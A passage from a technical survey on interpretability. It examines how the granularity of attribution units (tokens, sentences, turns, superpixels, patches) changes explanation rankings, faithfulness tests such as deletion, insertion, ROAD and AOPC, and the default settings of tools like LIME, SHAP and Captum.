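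Even when the search selects the right sentence, its final ranking mixes units of very different sizes. Suppose the top sentence scores 0.6 and is divided into three words that score 0.2 each, while an undivided sentence scores 0.3. The undivided sentence then ranks first, although it scored half as much as the top sentence in the first round. Readers can compare words within a sentence, but they can't directly compare a word with a whole sentence.

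### Words or sentences in a conversation

In a long conversation, the most useful unit may be a whole turn (a user message, a model reply or a tool result). In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace a claim in a model's answer back to the earlier turns it depends on, then trace those turns back in the same way. At each step, the method scores pieces of the earlier conversation and gives each turn the highest score of any piece in it.

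They tested whether the pieces should be words or sentences, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three ways of scoring them. Average attention takes the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and averages them over the whole network. AT2 learns how much weight to give different parts of the network's attention. AttnTrace computes attention repeatedly on random portions of the text.

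The test covered 62 claims from ten conversations in the ConFETTI collection and 60 claims from ten in TauBench. The main measure, edge F1, rates how well the links found between turns match an annotated reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. For average attention, sentences scored 0.16 higher than words on ConFETTI and 0.13 higher on TauBench. For AT2, sentences scored 0.11 higher on ConFETTI. Tang and colleagues call the TauBench result for AT2 smaller and mixed, but still conclude that sentences are best for AT2 on both collections.

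AttnTrace worked better with words. On TauBench, using words raised its edge F1 by 0.07 and the share of original sources it found by 0.28. Tang and colleagues suggest that smaller pieces give AttnTrace's random sampling finer control over what to include. They still chose sentences for all three methods because AttnTrace takes much longer with words.

They say sentences work better for average attention because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words. If the pieces are words, a single comma can then give a whole turn a high score. They say such spikes average out when the pieces are sentences. But their formula adds up the attention within a sentence instead of averaging it, so a spike remains in the total, and only the rest of the sentence can outweigh it.

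Each turn gets one score whether the units are words or sentences, so the experiment partly compares two pooling rules (ways of combining several scores into one). With words, a turn gets the score of its highest-scoring word, and with sentences, it gets the largest sum of attention in any of its sentences. Suppose one turn contains a comma that scores 0.08 and nothing else of note, and another has a sentence of ten words that score 0.02 each. The first turn ranks higher with words (0.08 to 0.02), and the second ranks higher with sentences (0.20 to 0.08).

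The evidence comes from only one model and 20 conversations. Language models produced most of the annotations, which mark turns that contain the relevant information, whether or not those turns influenced the model. In TauBench, a different model had written the replies that Llama read. The results are therefore stronger evidence about finding sources in a transcript than about what caused the original answers.

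Splitting a text into sentences can still leave too many units to manage. Tang and colleagues also tried ContextCite, which hides different sets of sentences and fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs. ConFETTI conversations had a median of 77 sentences, but each explanation used only 64 masks. This gives fewer equations than unknowns, so the scores depend on the surrogate's built-in bias toward solutions in which most scores are zero. Scoring whole turns first would reduce the unknowns, since the conversations average 17 turns.

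### How pooling rules can reverse the order

Sentences, like image regions, can rank differently by the sum, mean and maximum of their token scores. A fourth rule adds up only the positive scores. Suppose a sentiment model calls a review positive. In the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess", "superb" scores 0.6, "mess" scores −0.5 and the other eight words score 0. In "I enjoyed it", "enjoyed" scores 0.3 and the other two words score 0. The sentence about the acting and plot ranks higher by the maximum and the positive sum, but lower by the sum and the mean.

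| Rule | "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess" | "I enjoyed it" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sum of positive scores | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With the same word scores, the short sentence ranks first by sum and mean, and the long one ranks first by maximum and positive sum. The sum measures a sentence's overall effect, while the positive sum measures how much support for the prediction it contains.

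If all blocks have the same number of tokens, averaging the token scores ranks the blocks in the same order as adding them up, because every sum is divided by the same number. But equal blocks can split a sentence, putting "superb" in one block and "mess" in the next, which would change both blocks' scores.

The positive sum is biased towards long sentences, even when they have no effect. Suppose every word in a 40-word sentence has a true score of zero, and the estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors in the plain sum tend to cancel, so it averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The positive sum leaves out the negative errors and averages about 0.80, more than either sentence in the table. Anyone who uses this rule should therefore compare a sentence's positive sum with that of a sentence of the same length whose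 words have no effect.

The QUACKIE results of Rychener and colleagues include both the sum and the maximum of the same token scores. On the Wikipedia passages, the sum found the answer sentence more reliably in 13 of 14 comparisons. The difference was at most 4 points for LIME and SHAP but about 8 and 10 points for the gradient. The exception was Integrated Gradients with the second classifier, where the maximum was about one point better. Because QUACKIE has only one relevant sentence per passage, it can't show which rule handles mixed evidence best.

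### What readers make of highlighted text

People can misread even correct scores. In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, word length shifted readers' ratings. A highlighted sentence covers a much larger area than a word, so the same bias might favor long sentences. But the researchers asked about individual words, so their results can't show whether this happens.

To test highlighted words and sentences, Zafar and colleagues asked three groups of crowdworkers to classify texts. One group saw no highlights, one saw highlighted words and one saw highlighted sentences. The highlights covered 10% of the text in both highlighted versions, with overlong sentences cut off to fit. That came to about 23 scattered words or one sentence in a typical film review, and about 260 words or 12 sentences in a Wikipedia article.

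| Texts | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct answers | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles, correct answers | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Film reviews, average time | 2,111 s | 2,084 s | 2,104 s |
| Wikipedia articles, average time | 2,292 s | 3,134 s | 2,047 s |

Zafar and colleagues' own tests don't support their claim that sentences were significantly better than words. After correcting for several comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.017, but the differences in accuracy between words and sentences had p-values of 0.03 for reviews and 0.10 for articles. Even these p-values may be too low, because the test treats every answer as independent. Each participant classified 50 texts, so the 2,150 answers about reviews came from only about 43 people.

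For film reviews, people did best with no highlights. Their task was to find the correct label, not to predict the classifier's output, so highlights could help only by pointing to evidence they might otherwise miss. That is more likely in a 2,600-word Wikipedia article than in a short review whose author's opinion is usually obvious. People took longer on articles with highlighted words, perhaps because 260 scattered words are hard to read as an explanation.

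In an earlier version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 88 machine-learning practitioners whether they preferred explanations by sentence alone or MExGen's mixture of levels, and found no statistically significant difference. The two may still differ in usefulness, because people may like an explanation without learning more from it. But this result gives no reason to do the extra runs the mixture requires unless the reader needs to know which words in a sentence mattered.

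Whether words or sentences explain a text better depends on the question. In one of Rychener and colleagues' examples, the word "worst" was strong evidence that a film review was negative. Highlighting only that word makes the explanation quick to read, while highlighting its sentence shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay. A display could combine the two by colouring the word and leaving the rest of its sentence visible. The sentence would provide context without a score of its own, and the reader would need to know that the colour applies only to the word.

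## How does the unit affect the result of a faithfulness test?

In a deletion test, the researcher chooses which units to hide at each step, and they can differ from the units that the attribution method scored. A researcher can test a LIME map of 30 superpixels by hiding 224 pixels at a time, or test a pixel map by hiding whole superpixels. The test is also called pixel flipping, or region perturbation when each step hides a block of pixels.

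### One explanation, two tests

Suppose a photograph is divided into a four-by-four grid of squares, and a classifier's output for "dog" is 1. Hiding the square with the muzzle, in the top left quarter of the picture, lowers the output by 0.6. Hiding the square with a paw, in the bottom right quarter, lowers it by 0.4. Hiding any of the other 14 squares has no effect. The effects are additive, so an explanation that scores the muzzle square 0.6, the paw square 0.4 and the rest 0 is exactly right.

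One test hides a square at a time, in order of score. Another adds up the scores in each quarter and hides a quarter at a time.

| Share of the image hidden | Output when hiding squares | Output when hiding quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 6.25% | 0.4 | (no step) |
| 12.5% | 0 | (no step) |
| 25% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.056 | 0.225 |

Both curves go from 1 to 0.4 to 0, but each step is four times as wide when the test hides quarters, so the area under the curve is four times as large. Since a smaller area counts as better, the same correct explanation scores much worse with quarters.

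SRG doesn't solve this, because it also depends on the unit. Hiding the least influential parts first gives an area of 0.944 with squares and 0.775 with quarters. Subtracting the areas in the table from these gives an SRG of 0.89 with squares and 0.55 with quarters.

The example is extreme because two squares hold all the evidence. If each of the 16 squares contributed 1/16, both curves would be straight lines with an area of 0.5.

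### Ties inside a segment

The opposite mismatch occurs when the test uses smaller units than the explanation. Suppose the explanation scores whole quarters, with 0.6 for the top left and 0.4 for the bottom right, and the test hides single squares. The four squares in a quarter then have the same score, so the explanation doesn't determine which of them to hide first.

The area is 0.13 if the muzzle and the paw come first in their quarters and 0.32 if they come last. The average over random orders is 0.225, the same as for hiding whole quarters, though this equality depends on the effects being additive.

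With 30 superpixels in an image of 50,176 pixels, each superpixel has about 1,670 pixels with the same attribution score. A test that hides 224 pixels per step needs seven or eight steps to hide one superpixel. If the sorting routine keeps tied pixels in their original order, the test hides each superpixel row by row from the top, so the result could depend on how high up in the superpixel the evidence is. Breaking ties at random avoids this bias, but it scatters holes across the superpixel, which can affect the classifier differently from hiding the whole superpixel at once.

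### Counting units or counting pixels

Superpixels differ in size, so the horizontal axis of the curve can show either the number of segments hidden or the area hidden. Suppose an image has ten segments and only two affect the output. Hiding each of these lowers the output by 0.5, but one covers 5% of the image and the other 45%.

If the axis counts segments, hiding either of the two first gives an area under the curve of 0.1. If it counts pixels, the area is 0.15 when the small segment is hidden first and 0.35 when the large one is.

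Segments can be ranked by the sum or the mean of their pixel scores. If the segments' effects add up, ranking by the sum gives the smallest possible area under the curve when the axis counts segments, and ranking by the mean does when it counts pixels. A comparison of the two rules can therefore favor either one, depending on the axis.

### Scattered pixels and solid regions

The top-ranked pixels in a pixel map are often scattered, while a superpixel map ranks solid regions. Hiding 10% of an image as thousands of scattered pixels disturbs texture and edges everywhere, but hiding one region of the same size leaves the rest of the image intact. This extra damage can make the pixel map look better in a deletion test, which rewards a drop in the model's score. The pixel map can look worse in an insertion test, because a complete ear on a blank background is easier to recognise than the same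 number of scattered pixels.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues report results that fit this pattern in *Learn to Rank* (2026). Their method, AHA, trains a network to produce pixel maps that score well on deletion and insertion. During training, they ranked the cells of grids that varied at random from 7×7 to 28×28, because ranking single pixels could have let the network exploit weaknesses of the classifier. They also penalised isolated peaks.

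The table compares AHA with TIS for the predicted class on 50,000 ImageNet images. TIS scores the patches that a vision transformer takes as input. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Transformer's patches | Deletion, AHA | Deletion, TIS | Insertion, AHA | Insertion, TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.611 | 0.638 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 0.147 | 0.170 | 0.565 | 0.609 |

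The pixel maps did better on deletion and the patch maps on insertion, and both differences were larger with the larger patches. Schinagl and colleagues say AHA did well because it locates important areas more precisely than patches allow, but greater precision should help on insertion too. For the smaller patches, AHA overtook TIS on both tests after three more optimisation steps on each image, although those steps directly optimise the two test scores. The methods also differ in much more than their units, so this is only suggestive evidence about granularity.

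### How much does grouping itself contribute?

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*. They computed pixel scores with four gradient methods, then averaged the scores within superpixels, square patches or randomly chosen groups of pixels. They used the same number of groups in each case.

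Besides deletion and insertion, they used μFidelity, which hides random regions and measures the correlation between a region's average score and the drop in the predicted class's probability. The table averages their results for the four methods on 200 ImageNet images, in percent.

| Scores averaged within | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
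|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single pixels) | 12.8 | 59.2 | 31.2 |
| Superpixels | 13.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 |
| Squares | 20.0 | 60.4 | 28.8 |
| Random groups | 22.4 | 45.7 | 22.2 |

Averaging alone doesn't improve faithfulness, since random groups did worse than single pixels on all three tests. Averaging over neighbouring pixels gives a small gain on insertion, but squares did worse than single pixels on deletion with all four methods. The rest of the superpixels' gain on insertion comes from fitting the groups to the image. For the plain gradient, insertion rose from 54.2 with pixels to 58.0 with squares and 62.9 with superpixels, so a little under half of the total gain came from grouping neighbours.

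The random groups also show how strongly the shape of the hidden area affects a test. Each group contains pixels from all over the image, so its average score should carry little information about location. Yet random groups did almost as well as squares on deletion, and slightly better for SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image). On insertion they were about 15 points behind. This again suggests that scattered pixels get better results on deletion and solid regions get better results on insertion.

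One benefit, stability, does come from grouping itself. Gong and colleagues wanted maps that change less when a network is retrained. They prove that averaging within fixed groups never increases the distance between a network's gradient map and the map of an ideally trained network. The proof holds for any grouping, even a random one, because averaging removes differences within each group and adds none. At the extreme, a single group covering the whole image gives a very stable map with no information about location.

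They found that small superpixels made the maps of separately trained networks much more alike and lowered μFidelity only slightly, while very large ones reduced both similarity and μFidelity. They recommend 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels per image, far more than LIME's usual number of queries can support.

The experiment lacks a control that shuffles the scores among the same superpixels, so part of the gain on insertion could come from the shapes of the superpixels, regardless of their scores.

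### Outlines that reveal the object

The shape of a hidden region can reveal the class, as the grey band-aid's did. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their test hides the highest-scoring pixels of every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Retraining makes the network used to images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the hidden pixels were informative.

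But the new network can also learn from the holes. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, and the test then hides the object. The new network learns that a hole on the left means "left" and remains accurate, so the good explanation scores badly.

Rong and colleagues express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after filling,

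I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information the filled image carries about the class, which limits how accurate a new network can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. I(M; C) is the information the mask carries by itself. The last term can cancel I(M; C), but only if the mask is hard to recover from the filled image. A fixed fill colour makes the mask easy to recover, so the last term is close to zero and the mask still leaks information about the class.

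To see how much the masks reveal, a network was trained on them alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that is harder to detect. They set each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also hidden, they solve a system of equations for all the values at once. They add a little random noise to keep the network from recognising the pattern. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), uses this fill and does not retrain the network.

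When hidden pixels were filled with a fixed colour, hiding the most relevant pixels first and hiding the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods. The rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. The new fill raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

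Rong and colleagues masked individual pixels, so their evidence about larger units is indirect. Superpixels that follow edges probably reveal more than squares of the same size. The new fill may also hide large units less well. To test how easily a network could detect the fill, they hid pixels at random, and most pixels hidden this way have visible neighbours unless a large share of the image is hidden. Inside a large superpixel, averaging inwards from the border produces a smooth patch that a network could learn to recognise.

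Two tests that Schinagl and colleagues ran on the same 5,000 images show how much the fill can affect a comparison. With black for deletion and blur for insertion, AHA's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.716, compared with 0.565 for TIS. In ROAD, the corresponding difference between the two removal orders was 0.555 for AHA and 0.543 for TIS. The advantage of AHA's pixel map over TIS's patch map shrank from 0.151 to 0.012, although both maps were the same in the two tests.

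### Why removal orders and fills disagree

In the 40 test setups of Blücher and colleagues, the ranking of attribution methods depended on both the fill and the removal order. The table shows how three methods ranked, from best to worst, in one of their examples. IG stands for Integrated Gradients, and saliency is the absolute value of the gradient.

| Fill | Most influential hidden first | Least influential hidden first |
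|---|---|---|
| Pixels from another training image | IG, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, IG |
| Inpainting by a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, IG | IG, LRP, saliency |

IG ranks first or last depending on the setup. Blücher and colleagues explain such reversals with a random baseline. They hide the superpixels in random order and compute the area under the curve of the original class's probability. This area serves as a reference point and also measures how well the network handles the fill that replaces the hidden superpixels.

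Suppose a fill disrupts the network's predictions so much that the random baseline is 0.1. Hiding the most influential parts first can improve on this by at most 0.1, since an area can't be negative. All the methods' scores then fall in a narrow range, where small errors can change their order. Hiding the least influential parts first allows an improvement of up to 0.9. With a realistic fill and a baseline of 0.7, the largest possible improvement is 0.7 when the most influential parts are hidden first and 0.3 when the least influential parts are.

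The measurements are consistent with this account. As the random baseline rose, the attribution methods' results differed more when the most influential parts were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and less when the least influential parts were removed first (−0.92). With the lowest baselines, random scores outperformed established methods.

SRG adds the two improvements:

(baseline − area with most influential first) + (area with least influential first − baseline).

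The baseline cancels, leaving the difference between the two areas. Across the 40 setups, the variance of LRP's result was 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate orders but 0.0005 for SRG. The rankings still differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The dispute over baselines with *Back to the Baseline* suggests that this consistency may not extend to every fill.

SRG's variance of 0.0005 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.02 across tests that used between 25 and 5,000 superpixels. SRG is much less sensitive to the test's units here than in the example with the muzzle and the paw. The evidence in real photographs is probably spread more widely, and even 25 superpixels divide an image more finely than four quarters do.

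### The number and shape of the test's superpixels

Increasing the number of superpixels moves the random baseline in opposite directions for different fills. The network stayed more confident with large superpixels when the fill was simple, such as a mean colour or pixels from another image, but with small ones when the fill was inpainted, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. The baseline determines which removal order can separate the methods, so which order a finer segmentation can make more informative depends on the fill.

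Of the choices that Blücher and colleagues tested, the fill affected the random baseline most, with a typical spread of 0.188. The spread was 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels.

They also tested which choice best predicted whether a setup would produce the most common ranking of methods. When the most influential parts were hidden first, the correlation was 0.57 for both the number of superpixels and the fill. When the least influential parts were hidden first, it was 0.53 for the number and 0.41 for the fill. The fills have no natural order, so the researchers tried every possible order and reported the highest correlation, which gives the fill an advantage. Granularity may therefore affect which method wins at least as much as the fill does, although it moves the baseline less.

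Blücher and colleagues tested the effect of shape by comparing squares, two versions of SLIC and SAM's segments, using images with about 75 superpixels each. With simple fills, SAM's segments kept the network more confident than the other shapes did, which they link to information leaking through the outlines. With inpainting, SAM's segments left the network less confident, because large irregular regions are hard to fit into their surroundings. They conclude that SAM's segments are generally not worth the effort in such tests. But the 40 setups behind the conflicting rankings varied only the number of superpixels, the fill and the network, so they don't show how often shape changes which method ranks first.

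Their final benchmark also shows how a test can suit one method's units. They computed Shapley values for 25 superpixels and tested them by hiding those same superpixels. The Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47, compared with 0.35 for LRP, whose pixel scores they averaged within each superpixel. They conclude that methods based on hiding parts of the image are more faithful than methods that score pixels, but two of their hiding-based methods scored lower than LRP, at 0.33 and 0.25.

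They did check what happens when the explanation and the test use different fills, and the SRG of the Shapley values fell to 0.40 in the worst case. A similar check for units would compute Shapley values on one segmentation and test them on another.

### Choosing the settings to pick the winner

If reasonable settings give different rankings, someone can choose the settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They considered 18 combinations of three step sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise and a blur) and normalised or unnormalised scores. The step size is the number of pixels hidden at a time, and those pixels need not form a region.

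The table shows deletion scores for a network that detects pneumonia in small chest X-rays. Lower is better.

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each of the three methods can rank first under some settings, but on ImageNet saliency stayed first whichever method the settings were meant to favour. These searches could change the step size, fill and normalisation together, so the results don't show how much the step size contributed. On handwritten digits, changing only the fill, from noise to a blur, moved LRP from last to first.

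Step size also affects the scores directly. A probability can't exceed 1, but some of the ImageNet scores exceed 160, so Wickstrøm and colleagues seem to have added up the outputs over all steps without dividing by the number of steps. If so, doubling the step size would roughly halve the score even if the curve stayed the same, because a 784-pixel image takes 28 steps of 28 pixels but only 14 steps of 56. When they chose settings separately for each method, LRP's score on the digits fell from 25.20 to 7.86, and some of that improvement may come from a change in the number of steps. All methods in each row of the table share the same settings, so the summing doesn't affect their order within a row.

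They propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to select a convenient result, but the average still depends on which combinations someone includes.

### Removing real parts

A fill is only a substitute for an image that never contained the part. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth made such images in *FunnyBirds* (2023) by rendering 50 species of artificial birds, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. To remove the beak, the software renders the same scene without it. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not unusual input for the network.

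To compare methods that use different units, Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into scores for the five parts, for example by adding up the pixel scores within each part. In their single deletion test, they remove one part at a time and calculate the rank correlation between these scores and the resulting changes in the network's output. In other tests, they remove all the parts that an explanation marks as important, or keep only those parts, and check whether the predicted species changes.

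Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The methods often identified the important parts but were less reliable at ranking them. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, which the researchers suggest may be because the parts are small and these methods locate evidence imprecisely.

A drawback of adding up pixel scores is that a map spreading its score evenly over the whole bird would rank the wings above the beak only because the wings are larger.

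Real removal doesn't eliminate redundancy either, because a bird's species may be recognisable from only some of its parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the single deletion test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Removing pairs of parts as well would show where this assumption fails.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the standard tests for text, are similar to deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness hides the highest-scoring units, so a large fall in the output is a good result, while sufficiency keeps only those units, so a large fall is a bad one. Some studies use a fixed cutoff for the highest-scoring units, and others average the results over all cutoffs.

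Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, use the average, called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [f(x) − f(x with the first i units hidden)], summed over i = 1 to N.

Here f is the model's output and N is the number of units. Hiding units in order from highest score to lowest measures comprehensiveness, and hiding them from lowest to highest measures sufficiency.

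Perfect explanations of different models can get different scores. In one example, four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50. In another, the contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the scores are 0.90 and 0.35. The second model looks easier to explain only because it relies on fewer features.

Changing the units has a similar effect on a single model. Suppose the features in the first example are words, with the two strongest forming one phrase and the other two forming another. The phrases contribute 0.7 and 0.3, so using them as units gives a comprehensiveness of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.65. If the whole text is one unit, both scores are 1. The last step always hides everything and makes up 1/N of the average, so it matters more when there are fewer units. In this example, larger units therefore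 make comprehensiveness look better and sufficiency look worse.

Interactions between inputs can move the scores in the opposite direction. Edin and colleagues describe two models, each with four inputs in two pairs, where one pair is worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. One model needs only one input from a pair to produce the pair's effect, while the other needs both. The table shows the best possible comprehensiveness, with the column for pairs calculated from the paper's formulas.

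| Model | Four separate inputs | Two pairs as units |
|---|---|---|
| Either member is enough | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Both members are needed | 0.925 | 0.85 |

With pairs as units, the two models become indistinguishable. The best score rises for the model with redundancy and falls for the model that needs both members of a pair.

### The top 20% of what?

A fixed cutoff can also hide different amounts of text depending on the unit. Suppose a text has 100 words in five sentences of 30, 25, 25, 14 and 6 words. Hiding the top 20% of units hides 20 words if the units are words, but anywhere from 6 to 30 words if they are sentences, depending on which sentence ranks highest. In a text with four sentences, 20% is less than one sentence, so the test hides either nothing or one sentence, which is on average a quarter of the text.

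Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the limit in words or tokens when they tested MExGen, which is fairer. But whole sentences rarely fit a limit exactly. If the limit is 20 words and the highest-ranked sentence has 30, the researcher has to exceed the limit, cut the sentence short or skip to a shorter one, and each option tests something different. Plotting the whole curve against the share of text hidden avoids choosing a single limit.

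Removing the same number of words can still damage a text by different amounts. Rychener and colleagues found that scattered gaps make a text less natural than a missing sentence does, so a word-level explanation may get a higher comprehensiveness score partly because the remaining text is broken. The "soft" tests that Zhao and Aletras used have no cutoff, but comparing words with sentences would still require the same total amount of perturbation for both.

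### Normalising by the best and worst possible scores

To make AOPC scores comparable, Edin and colleagues rescale each one by the limits for that model and input:

normalised score = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC).

The limits come from trying different orders of hiding the units. Ten units can be hidden in 3.6 million orders, so beam search is used for longer texts. It builds the orders one unit at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial orders at each step.

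On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. Normalising the scores substantially changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations but largely preserved the ranking of attribution methods.

This matters for studies of tokenizers that compare different models. Zhao and Aletras divided their faithfulness scores by the result for random attribution scores, which provides a common reference point, but the best possible result can still vary between models.

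Normalising can also help when the units differ, because it removes differences in the highest and lowest possible scores. But the normalised score measures only how well an explanation ranks its own units. An explanation that ranks two long sentences correctly gets a perfect comprehensiveness score of 1, and so does one that ranks 50 words correctly, although the word-level explanation locates the evidence far more precisely. If the whole text is a single unit, the highest and lowest scores are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero.

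### What a fair comparison needs

To compare explanations made in different units, a researcher should test both by hiding the same parts of the input. Suppose one explanation scores 30 superpixels and another scores 49 squares. The researcher can turn each into a pixel map by giving every pixel its region's score divided by the number of pixels in the region. Each test unit, such as a small square from a grid that matches neither division, then gets the average score of the pixels inside it. The researcher should hide tied units in random order and average the result over several runs.

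No set of test units is neutral, because hiding small squares damages an image differently from hiding large superpixels. Repeating the test with a few unit sizes and shapes shows whether the result depends on them. If each explanation scores better only when the test hides that explanation's own units, the test hasn't shown that either is more faithful. It also helps to remove units in both orders, most important first and least important first, and to fill the hidden areas in more than one way, because the result can depend on these choices too.

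Researchers should compare the curves at equal hidden area for images and equal hidden length for text. If a step would overshoot the chosen share, they can interpolate linearly between the two nearest steps, as long as they report doing so. When the models have different tokenizers, it is better to measure text length in words or characters than in tokens.

Each explanation also needs a random ranking in its own units as a control. The researcher shuffles the 30 superpixel scores among the superpixels and the 49 square scores among the squares, then puts both through the same conversion and test, and repeats this many times. A random ranking of single pixels would be unsuitable because the test would hide scattered pixels for the control but solid regions for the explanation. The two controls can get different test results even when neither contains information about the model, as Delaunay's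 random scores did for tokens and words.

In the example with the muzzle and the paw, a random order gives an average area of 0.5 for both squares and quarters. The explanation improves on this by 0.444 when the test hides squares and by 0.275 when it hides quarters. Both are the largest improvements possible with those test units, so the gap between them comes entirely from the units. If papers reported the random result, the explanation's result and the best result a search can find, readers could see how well a method ordered its units and how much a perfect order could achieve with them.

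## Which units do papers and tools use by default?

Many explanations use whatever units the software supplies. The table lists common defaults, with unit counts for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph or a 200-word English text. The counts for LIME and for tokens are estimates.

| Tool or model | Default unit | Number of units | Must the user choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, images | Quickshift superpixels | 70 to 100 | No |
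| LIME, text | Distinct words | 120 to 140 | No |
| SHAP's partition method, images | Rectangles from repeated halving | Depends on the query budget | No |
| SHAP's partition method, text | Nested spans of tokens | About 260 tokens | No |
| Captum, images | Single numbers in the input | 150,528 | Yes, to get larger units |
| Captum, language models | Tokens, or parts that the user defines | About 260 tokens, or as many as the user defines | Yes |
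| RISE | Cells of a 7×7 grid | 49 | No |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/32 | Patches of 32×32 pixels | 49 | Fixed by the model |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | Patches of 16×16 pixels | 196 | Fixed by the model |
| Vision transformer ViT-L/14 | Patches of 14×14 pixels | 256 | Fixed by the model |

KernelSHAP isn't in the table because it leaves users to choose how to divide an image. It does have a default order for its masks, which Pihlgren and Främling imitated. The order starts with the fully hidden and the intact image, then hides or keeps one segment at a time, then moves on to pairs. With 49 segments, the first 100 masks cover everything up to single segments, and 400 masks cover only some of the pairs. SHAP's average SRG with 400 masks was 17.3% in this order and 22.3% when the masks were random.

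### LIME's superpixels

LIME's documentation lists the segmentation algorithm as an optional setting, and the code defaults to quickshift with a kernel size of 4, a maximum distance of 200 and a ratio of 0.2. The ratio weights colour against position, with larger values favouring colour (VLFeat, *Quick shift superpixels*). With these three values, a notebook on nbviewer got 68 superpixels from one photograph. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows an example with 72 superpixels and gives about 100 as the usual number in its experiments.

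Users can't set the number of quickshift superpixels directly. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, explains what determines it. Quickshift links each pixel to one with a higher density estimate, searching only a square window that extends three kernel sizes in each direction. A pixel with no denser neighbour in its window is a peak, and each peak produces one superpixel. In a flat area such as a clear sky, the estimates differ only through noise, so every pixel in the window is equally likely to have the highest one. If the window contains N pixels, each pixel is a peak with probability 1/N.

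With LIME's kernel size of 4, the window is 25 by 25 pixels, so N is 625. A blank 224 by 224 pixel image with a little camera noise would therefore have about 80 superpixels. Garreau's proof covers a slightly simplified algorithm and ignores the image's borders, but his experiments on real photographs show the same scaling.

The number of superpixels in a flat region grows with the region's size in pixels. Doubling the blank image's width and height would raise the count from about 80 to about 320 without adding any content. LIME would still use its default of 1,000 masks, so masks per superpixel would fall from about 12 to about 3.

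The maximum distance of 200 has no practical effect. The window keeps linked pixels within about 17 pixels of each other, and the low ratio shrinks the colour differences, so no link comes close to the limit. Larger segments require a larger kernel size, and doubling it cuts the number of superpixels to about a quarter.

Quickshift also adds tiny random noise to break ties between density estimates. LIME uses a new random seed for each explanation unless the user sets one, so two runs on the same photograph can use different superpixels. This matters most in perfectly uniform areas, such as the white background of a product photograph, where the noise alone can determine the locations of the density peaks.

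The fill colour defaults to each segment's average colour, but the documentation's entry for it contains only the word "TODO".

### The same name with other settings

"LIME with quickshift" can mean quite different units in different software. The image-processing library scikit-image, which supplies the algorithm, defaults to a kernel size of 5 and a maximum distance of 10. With these settings, the distance limit reduces the search area to a disc with a radius of 10 pixels, and Garreau's argument gives about 160 superpixels for the blank image. VisuaLIME, another implementation of LIME, sets the maximum distance to 6, which gives about 440.

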